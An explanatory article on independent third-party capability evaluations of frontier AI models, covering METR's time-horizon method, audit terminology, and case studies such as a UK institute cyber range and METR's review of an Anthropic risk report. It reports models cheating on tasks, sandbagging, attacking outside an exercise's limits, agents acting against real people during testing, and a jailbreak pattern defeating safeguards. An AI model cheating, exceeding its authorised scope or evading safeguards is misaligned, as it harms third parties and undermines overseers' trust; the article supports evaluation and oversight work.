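# Independent third-party capability evaluations of AI systems: when they are needed, how they are done and how to judge them

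## What an independent capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when the testers make a serious effort to bring out its abilities. It is independent when the testers work for an organisation that the developer neither owns nor controls. Most of the abilities tested could cause serious harm. Examples are breaking into computer networks, giving practical help with a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out long projects without supervision, and speeding up AI research. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run these tests on their own models, and many have committed to basing their precautions on the results. Since 2023, several have also let outsiders test their models.

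Some tests are sets of written questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Others rely on expert judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of biology specialists who tried out their own scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, then scored how much its guidance would help a novice. Much current testing uses agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, as a person at a computer would.

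### One task from start to finish

One example is munge_data, a small agent task from METR, a research non-profit that tests how well models work on their own. The model gets some example files and has to infer the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a Python script to apply them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates the task at 56 minutes of human work. For most tasks in the suite, such ratings come from timing paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience as they attempted the task.

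A language model alone only produces text, so the testers put it inside a harness, which is software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, and returns the output. The harness repeats this cycle until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers first try the model on a small practice set, choose a harness that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to its ability before running it on the scored tasks.

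In a run of munge_data, the model might list the files, read the examples, write and run a first script, notice that one field is wrong, correct the rule and submit. An automatic scorer then marks the submission. For tasks of this kind, the pass mark is the target score that the human testers were also trying to reach. METR runs each task six separate times because the same model can pass once and fail the next time. Software and human reviewers then check the runs for reward hacking, which means getting the score through a shortcut instead of doing the work.

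If four of the six runs pass, the testers can say that this model, in this harness and with this budget, can do this task at least some of the time. They cannot say precisely how often, because four passes out of six are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Six failures would not have proved that the model cannot do the task, because a better harness or a larger budget might have turned some of them into passes.

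Broader claims need more tasks. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. From results across the suite, Kwa and colleagues estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which they predict it will succeed half the time. They fit a curve that amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Take a model with a two-hour horizon and, for simplicity, β = 1. Its predicted chance on a 56-minute task is 68%, and on an eight-hour task 20%. To reach 80% the task would have to be as short as 30 minutes. That gap is realistic: among the models Kwa and colleagues measured, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one.

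A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. The human times also come from people who were new to each problem. When Kwa and colleagues timed people making real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The curve also describes individual tasks poorly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but METR found that it always passed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed another third.

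A test suite may also lack tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound on the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but the tests gave only a lower bound. METR judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on other evidence, including the trend across earlier models and information from Anthropic.

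### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

A model that declines to explain how to culture a dangerous virus may still be able to, so capability testers want refusals removed. OpenAI has given outside groups working on biology and cybersecurity versions of its models both with and without the usual protections. In a test of safeguards, the testers leave the refusal training, filters and monitors on and attack them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes one such test, in which experts from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden content across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. This result shows a weakness in the safeguards, but it doesn't measure how well the model can hack without them.

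Testing what a model can do is different from testing whether it lies, cheats or works around its overseers when nobody has asked it to. Researchers usually call this second subject propensity, or treat it as part of alignment, which is how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Strong elicitation is unsuitable for testing propensity, because pushing a model hard to deceive shows very little about how it behaves unprompted. OpenAI's playbook sets propensity aside as unresolved.

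Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model) gives separate results for what the model can do and what it refuses to do. To measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training, which did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic separately tested whether the ordinary version refuses malicious requests and found that it refused less often than any other model in the comparison.

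In practice the categories overlap, because a tendency such as cheating can distort a capability score. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, would lower a score.

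### First, second and third parties

The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" come from auditing. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system. In a second-party evaluation, the tester has a stake in the developer or a business tie to it, as a customer, investor or contractor does. In a third-party evaluation, the tester is an organisation with no such stake or tie.

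Writers disagree about how separate the evaluator must be from the developer. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) requires only that the tester be a different organisation from the developer, and most writing on frontier AI follows that usage. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, uses a stricter definition, in which a third party has no contract with the company. By that definition, much of what is now called third-party evaluation is second-party work, because outsiders who test an unreleased model nearly always sign an agreement to get access. METR, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and warned readers not to treat the result as robust formal oversight.

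Some evaluators are hard to classify even under the looser definition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Microsoft's AI Red Team among OpenAI's external testers, along with the British and American government institutes. But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models, so "second party" seems a better description.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

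People use the words "evaluation", "verification", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate them. It is a proposal with 48 authors, several of them from organisations that do this kind of work or hope to. It defines *evaluation* broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that run them. *Verification* means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. *Assessment* covers both. An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard.

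A capability evaluation is therefore one narrow kind of evaluation, and it may or may not form part of an audit. Two pieces of METR's work from autumn 2026 show how it differs from other kinds. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A month later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument about the danger from misaligned models, using only the internal report. The reviewers could test the reasoning but relied on Anthropic for the facts, so their review does not meet Brundage and colleagues' definition of verification.

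A full audit would need both sorts of work, along with records, staff interviews and a standard to judge against. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction error", where someone examines one component carefully and then draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. A capability score that is good, or reassuringly bad, can easily lead readers to make this mistake. Terms also vary between documents, so readers should check whose definitions a document follows. In OpenAI's playbook, an "evaluation" is a single test or measurement within a larger assessment.

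### Who does the testing

METR concentrates on long autonomous tasks and, increasingly, on whether models can do AI research. The METR list of evaluation reports has 15 entries from between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the other three concern Chinese models whose weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. METR now also uses evidence other than task runs. When METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on work with checkable answers, it relied mainly on a constrained contest in training a small language model quickly, plus a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic.

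Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models scheme, that is, covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend, and looks for related behaviour such as sandbagging. Much of its work is about what models tend to do more than what they can do, though it is also relevant to whether a model could deceive its overseers if it tried. SecureBio covers biology.

The two main government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have a wider remit. Both test safeguards as well as cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. The UK institute also maintains Inspect, the open-source evaluation software that METR now uses to run its own suite.

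The remaining evaluators are commercial firms. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5's hacking ability for OpenAI. General consultancies such as Accenture also sell AI testing and assurance, but that work is different from building a new test for an unreleased frontier model.

### Where the practice came from

Outside scrutiny of algorithms began with systems already in use. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica obtained the risk scores that a commercial program had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying gender from photographs, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Neither team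 needed the companies' permission. Both measured what a product was already doing to people, whereas a capability evaluation measures what someone could get a system to do.

That second kind of testing became publicly known with GPT-4 in March 2023. A small team at the Alignment Research Center got early access to the model and tested whether it could acquire resources and copy itself to new computers. The versions tested, which did not include the final one, could not do so effectively. *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Asterisk's interview with Beth Barnes, who led the team that later became METR, describes the danger threshold as the point where a model could plausibly replicate itself autonomously if humans did not resist. The team was still working out what should happen when a model crossed that threshold.

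Outside testing is now a regular part of many large releases. Until recently, evaluators often tested the final checkpoint (saved version) of a model at the very end of development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Developers have now begun to admit some evaluators much earlier, with access closer to an employee's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities have become harder to measure.

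Writers on capability evaluation often cite, and often confuse, two papers from the older tradition of algorithm auditing. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, 2020) is about internal audits, which a company's own staff carry out before release. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, 2022) is about the institutions that audits by outsiders would need. The 2020 framework is the wrong one to cite as a model for third-party evaluation, since its auditors work for the company they audit.

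## What outsiders add to a developer's own tests

A developer's staff know how they trained the model, can test it at any stage, and usually have far more computing power than a non-profit or a government team. Even if outsiders are not better testers overall, there are four reasons to use them: the developer gains from a favourable result, its staff share blind spots, outsiders may have expertise the company lacks, and the public cannot check confidential evidence.

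### Why a developer's own tests may fall short

A developer benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, because it can then release the model on schedule and with cheaper precautions. This incentive can affect the result even if nobody falsifies anything. Failed attempts never prove that a model lacks an ability, so a team that stops trying early can get a low score from a capable model. The team also decides how large a budget to allow, which failures to rerun and how to treat ambiguous results. People who hope for a low score may look harder for mistakes in high ones. Outside evaluators have no release date to meet, although those who rely on the developer for money or future access have a different reason to be lenient.

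Blind spots would remain even if the developer had no stake in the outcome. People who work together tend to use the same tools and make the same assumptions about how a model could cause harm, so a second internal check may repeat the mistakes of the first. Suppose that an internal team has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and an outside team has the same chance. The chance that both miss it is

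P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

where q is each team's chance of missing it and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), both teams miss the ability 9% of the time. With ρ = 0.5 the figure is 19.5%, and with ρ = 1 it is back to 30%, so the outside team has added nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters that outsiders bring their own tasks and harness. An outside team that reruns the developer's tests in the developer's software will probably make many of the same errors.

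Some of the knowledge that a test needs is also hard for a company to get by hiring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that working out how a model could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about methods and likely attackers. A government evaluator can build its tests with information that a company may not be allowed to see.

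Finally, much of the evidence for a safety claim is commercially secret or would be dangerous to publish. Readers cannot rerun a test on an unreleased model, and nobody should post a detailed transcript of a model helping with a biological weapon. An outsider who has signed a non-disclosure agreement can review this evidence and publish a judgement. Readers then have to trust the outsider as well as the developer, so the review helps only if the outsider has less at stake than the developer and is free to report bad news.

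### What developers want outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives the industry's view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report describes three functions of third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means that outsiders check the developer's own assessment. They may rerun its tests, usually only those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They may also review the method without running anything, asking for example whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only a general grasp of microbiology. Or they may review the whole argument from evidence to conclusion, looking for gaps such as treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety. Rerunning a test can expose coding errors but not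 flaws in its design. A review on paper can find those flaws, though it will miss errors that occur only when the test runs.

For robustness, outsiders test the same safety claim with their own methods or attack the model's safeguards. The forum argues that confidence should rise when independent parties reach similar conclusions in different ways, which is the case of low ρ above. Supplementation is closer to ordinary consulting. For instance, a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the company to use internally.

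This account covers blind spots and missing expertise well but contains much less about conflicts of interest. The AI Security Institute lists the absence of such conflicts as the first benefit of independent evaluation, and adds that an independent evaluator can choose which risks to examine. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, with independent methods added as a model gets closer. This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but the developer normally makes the first estimate of how close the model is to a threshold.

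### An outside test that supported the developer's rating

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results that supported a rating OpenAI had given its own models. "Critical" is the top tier for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. A model reaches this tier if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one tier lower, at "High". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out Critical.

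Short hacking exercises are a poor test of the second of these abilities. When the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete a year or so earlier. But each exercise isolates particular skills, and a real intrusion requires dozens of linked steps across several machines. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own.

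The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. The institute had left a weak route in earlier ranges for models to find, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness that the designers and reviewers had missed.

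The institute ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, no internet access and no human help. The results were as follows.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The much-quoted figure of five hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% on this network, and the results give little idea of how success would vary between companies' networks.

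The institute also misconfigured its test, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models still had no login credentials, but the institute says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. In the next version, it plans to test starting from outside the network and starting from inside it separately.

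This matters for the rating because OpenAI's definition refers to attacks carried out from start to finish, and the error made the start easier. The institute still concluded that its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. That seems reasonable for the later stages of an attack, where the models had to find their own way through a defended network, but the evidence on getting in from outside is weaker. The test also had no security team watching for intruders, so it does not show whether the models would have escaped notice. However, the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

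In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this was robustness work because the institute used its own test. Another outside evaluator, Irregular, had found a similar jump by a different method. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular did the work with OpenAI, so it was less independent of the company than a government body is, but the agreement between two quite different tests makes it less likely that a quirk in either one produced the jump.

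The episode is only weak evidence about conflicts of interest, because OpenAI had already chosen the most serious rating on its own scale, so the institute had no optimistic rating to correct. The company's incentives were also mixed. A Critical rating brings restrictions, and OpenAI limited the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users, but the rating also makes the product look very capable. The test was also less useful to the public because of its timing. The institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, but its results came out on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI published its system card on 17 November.

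Outside experts did not foresee the speed of progress, either. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the pace surprised the institute, whose chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

Earlier work by the same institute fits OpenAI's account less well. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test in which the model's only task was to complete a cybersecurity exercise, in an environment that other language models simulated. GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside the limits of the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

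The institute was testing propensity and had turned off the filters meant to block such behaviour. Both findings can be true, since a model may improve on average and get worse in one kind of situation. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary would not have expected the institute's result, and a second set of tests can reveal such gaps.

### An outside review that found the evidence inadequate

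METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is a better example of what outsiders do when they disagree. In that report, dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The review traces the argument back to its evidence. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

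The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so sixteen such answers could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

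Five of the 16 did not choose that lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But nobody asked the other 11 to reconsider, though some of them may also have misread the question, so the follow-up could only reduce the number of worrying answers.

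The survey's wording also favoured a reassuring result. It began with a statement to staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule out a higher risk level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these minor problems. Based on its own controlled trials with software developers, it also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

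One error came to light only in correspondence, and readers of the public report could not have found it. Of the five people Anthropic contacted, one never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

METR objected to the reasoning as well as the survey. Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate AI research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and people chose the direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

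METR still agreed that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, it wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Neither kind of evidence could have supported Anthropic's conclusion when the model came out.

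The direct effects of the review were modest. METR wrote two versions of its review, one covering the report as it stood on 27 April and one that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second version omits the complaint about the miscounted answer and one minor issue, but keeps the significant objections to the survey's answer options and to the overall argument. METR (2026) had followed a similar process in March with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. It reviewed the 11 February version, then a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to change the public text to match the revision.

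Anthropic's next general risk report came out in August 2026. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of its board and has no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review of these reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not done so and urged it to request one next time. METR continued to examine Anthropic's work in other ways, and by November it was reporting findings from inside the company.

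This case is the clearest support here for the points about incentives and confidential evidence. Anthropic staff wrote the survey, followed up the inconvenient answers and summarised the results, and each step made the model look a little safer. Outsiders noticed because they could see the list of questions and ask about individual responses. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it, so readers learned about these problems partly because the company allowed it.

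### What happened to companies named in an audit

*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Raji and Buolamwini, is the best-known attempt to measure whether public audits change the companies they name. It followed up on Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of facial gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the maker of Face++). Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three companies' software, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They used the same 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries.

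| Company | Named in first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved, and all three had lower error rates for this group than the other two, Amazon and Kairos, as one would expect if being named had pushed them to act. But there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have improved too, or may have started with higher error rates. With only five companies, other differences between them could also explain part of the gap. And a company that knew what kind of photographs the auditors used could improve on those without improving as much on others.

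The comparison is also hard to apply to frontier models. A high error rate on women's faces is a defect that customers want fixed, and any outsider could measure it by paying for the service. The ability to break into networks often also makes a model useful for defending them, so a developer may prefer to restrict access rather than remove the ability. When the test is done before release and under a contract, the developer may also be able to limit the kind of publicity that probably helped in 2018.

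No study has compared similar frontier models with and without outside evaluation. Such a study would be hard to do because there are few frontier developers, each new model differs from the last in many ways, and the harms in question are rare enough that their absence proves little. Developers that invite outsiders may also already be more careful, in which case their models would have a better record even if the outsiders contributed nothing. The cases above can show that an evaluator found a particular error or supported a particular rating, but not how often outside evaluation prevents harm.

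A developer could write down its rating and reasoning before outside evaluators begin, then publish that version next to the final one. Over several models, readers could count how often the outside work changed a conclusion, changed only the argument for it, or changed nothing. METR's paired reviews are a step in this direction.

### The costs of letting outsiders in

Outside testing can duplicate work that the developer has already done properly. Full replication takes a lot of computing and expert time, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that few people combine skill in testing models with deep knowledge of a dangerous field. Evaluators can reduce the waste by repeating only the results on which a decision depends, and by choosing subjects where they have something to add. The AI Security Institute says it chooses areas partly to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere. Some repetition is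 still useful, because it can reveal coding errors and results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. Relying more on the developer's earlier work saves time, but it also makes an outside team more likely to share the developer's mistakes.

Delay is a stronger objection when companies are competing to release models. In *Early lessons*, the institute estimated that light, automated testing takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. A deep assessment, with domain experts and perhaps trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks. METR's review of the risk report took just over seven weeks from its official start to the finished drafts. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

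The institute responded by starting with quick tests and running deeper ones only if the quick tests found something worrying. This keeps most delays short, but a quick test can miss an ability that a longer one would find, and the institute did not settle how well its quick tests predict the results of its deeper ones. Outsiders can also work while the developer is still running its own tests, if the developer lets them start early enough.

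Outside access also creates security risks. Evaluators may see unreleased models, unpublished methods and model versions with weaker safeguards, and each organisation with access is another that thieves could target. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to show that they can protect this material before receiving it, and developers to share no more than the work requires. Sharing less limits what a leak could expose, but it also lets a cautious developer withhold evidence that the evaluator needs.

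Besides the risk of theft, an outside evaluator can cause the kind of harm it is trying to measure. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Developers' own tests carry the same risk, since the institute also points to incidents during testing at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Evaluators usually address this risk by isolating the test. Zero Energy had no internet connection, and the simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra could not affect real systems. But isolation makes a test less realistic, and outside evaluation still increases the number of places where people run powerful models with their protections removed.

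The most serious drawback of outside testing may be false reassurance. A company can announce that independent experts have tested its model, and few readers will ask which version they tested, for how long or for what. Poor outside testing could be worse than none if it leads people to relax precautions they would otherwise have kept. The AI Security Institute accepted part of this criticism in its early essay, saying the science was too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe.

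Evaluators can reply that they can report a limited finding without endorsing the whole system. In its review of the risk report, METR separately rated whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR agreed with the central claim about catastrophe but found significant problems with the reasoning. A company that quoted only the agreement would be accurate but would mislead readers about how well it had made its case.

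## The internal audit that outside evaluators build on

Outside evaluators usually depend on records kept by the company they are evaluating, as METR did when it criticized Anthropic's staff survey. The best-known guide to producing such records is the internal audit framework in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020).

Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. They were thinking of products such as face classifiers, so they mostly discuss unfair or damaging treatment of the people a product affects, and much less the misuse of a dangerous ability. They wanted companies to catch such harm before launch. Outside auditors at the time could see only a product's outputs, while employees could also inspect the training data and unfinished versions of the model.

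The auditors compare a product with the ethical principles that the company has publicly adopted. This differs from ordinary quality control, which tests whether a product works reliably, because a power station can run reliably and still pollute. The paper acknowledges that critics find these principles vague, but treats them as the best available basis for an audit because the industry has no agreed standard.

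### The five stages

The stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, which give the framework its acronym, SMACTR. An "artifact" is a document that the company produces along the way. The paper illustrates the stages with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants software to screen for child abuse, similar to tools that real agencies have used. The other runs photo booths and wants the camera to take a picture when a customer smiles.

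In scoping, the product team hands over its requirements document and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors hardly touch the system at this stage. They write an ethical review of who the product is likely to affect, drawing on independent experts and marginalised groups because developers find it hard to see their own assumptions. They also write a social impact assessment, which estimates how severe the harms could be. The auditors use these documents to decide which harms to investigate. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be annoyed or excluded customers, while for the screening tool it is a child's death or the needless break-up of a family.

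Mapping also takes place before any testing. The auditors record who built each part of the system, outline how the parts fit together, read the files on earlier versions and interview staff. The interviews can bring out choices that a performance figure doesn't show. If the screening tool raises the alarm too readily, it overwhelms staff and may separate families that could have recovered, but if it raises the alarm too rarely, it misses children in danger. The engineers strike some balance between these errors whether or not anyone has discussed it. The auditors also start a list of possible failures, ranked to decide what to test first. The photo booth's list includes possible failures for people with autism and for people from cultures where a formal photograph calls for a straight face.

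For artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to see whether the product team has written all the expected documents. These include a model card, which describes a model's purpose, its performance for different groups of people and its known weaknesses, and a datasheet, which describes what is in a dataset and how it was collected. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the team write it. This stage determines whether the audit can go ahead and helps the auditors decide where to test. For example, the smile detector's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger, so older customers are an obvious group to check.

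In testing, the auditors start at the top of their ranked list of failures and choose inputs that might trigger them. For the screening tool, they would run a varied set of profiles and check whether the predictions differ by race or income. They then chart each risk as high, medium or low, based on its likelihood and severity, so managers can see what to deal with first.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the expectations set during scoping. They agree on a repair plan with the engineers and write a summary report, and the company's leaders decide what to do. The consultancy could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, turn the automatic trigger off by default, and then approve the product. It might delay or cancel the screening tool.

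Both cases are invented, and the paper describes no trial of the whole framework in a real company. It explains how to run such an audit but gives no evidence of how much harm the audit would prevent.

### Tools from aviation and medicine

Several of these documents come from older industries. When the paper appeared, American rules required makers of medical devices to keep a design history file, a running record of each design decision, review, test and change. Raji and colleagues want a similar file for algorithms, so that someone can later reconstruct why the team made its main decisions. This file is more useful to an outside evaluator than the summary report because it should contain the results and arguments that the summary leaves out.

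The checklist comes from aviation, along with the advice to avoid yes-or-no questions because people tick the boxes without thinking. Datasheets are modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components.

The ranking of failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method in safety engineering. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could go wrong and scores every failure. In the usual version, which Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) describe in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, the team multiplies three scores, normally from 1 to 10:

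R = S × L × D

where S is the severity of the failure, L is its likelihood, D is how hard it would be to detect (10 being the hardest) and R is the risk priority number. Raji and colleagues recommend FMEA but do not insist on this formula, and their own risk chart uses only severity and likelihood.

### An invented ranking, and how it flips

Suppose a developer has time to test only two of three possible dangerous capabilities thoroughly. Its staff give the following scores, which are invented for this example. D is how hard it would be for the developer to notice someone using the capability.

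| Possible capability | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical help with a biological weapon | 10 | 3 | 6 | 180 |
| Breaking into company networks unaided | 7 | 8 | 3 | 168 |
| Automating AI research | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 |

The developer would test biology first, then hacking. But if someone at the scoring meeting argues that biological help is less likely, and the group lowers its likelihood score from 3 to 2, the product falls to 120. Biology then drops from first place to last and no longer gets a thorough test, even though the model hasn't changed.

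A one-point change in likelihood changes the product by S × D, which is 60 points for biology and 21 for hacking. The ranking is therefore most sensitive to guesses about likelihood when the harm is severe and hard to notice. The likelihood score is also a guess at what the test would find. If that guess is too low, the developer may never run the test that would have corrected it.

Multiplying the scores is doubtful in any case because, as Shebl and colleagues point out, they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Suppose that the harm from the biological capability (severity 10) is 1,000 times as great as the harm from hacking (severity 7), and that their likelihood scores of 3 and 8 stand for chances of 1% and 40%. Ignoring detection, the expected harm from the biological capability is then 25 times that from hacking,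 yet the products of their scores are nearly equal. Even if the chance of biological help were only 0.5%, its expected harm would be more than 12 times as great.

Real rankings have the same problem. Staff at a British radiotherapy centre gave a higher product to unnecessarily coaching a patient's breathing (400) than to overriding a failed check on the radiation dose (360), even though they rated the first 5 for severity and the second 9. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* also reports that for 17 of the 34 failures on the original list, individual scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale before the group met to agree on them. An outsider who sees only the agreed score would not know about the disagreement.

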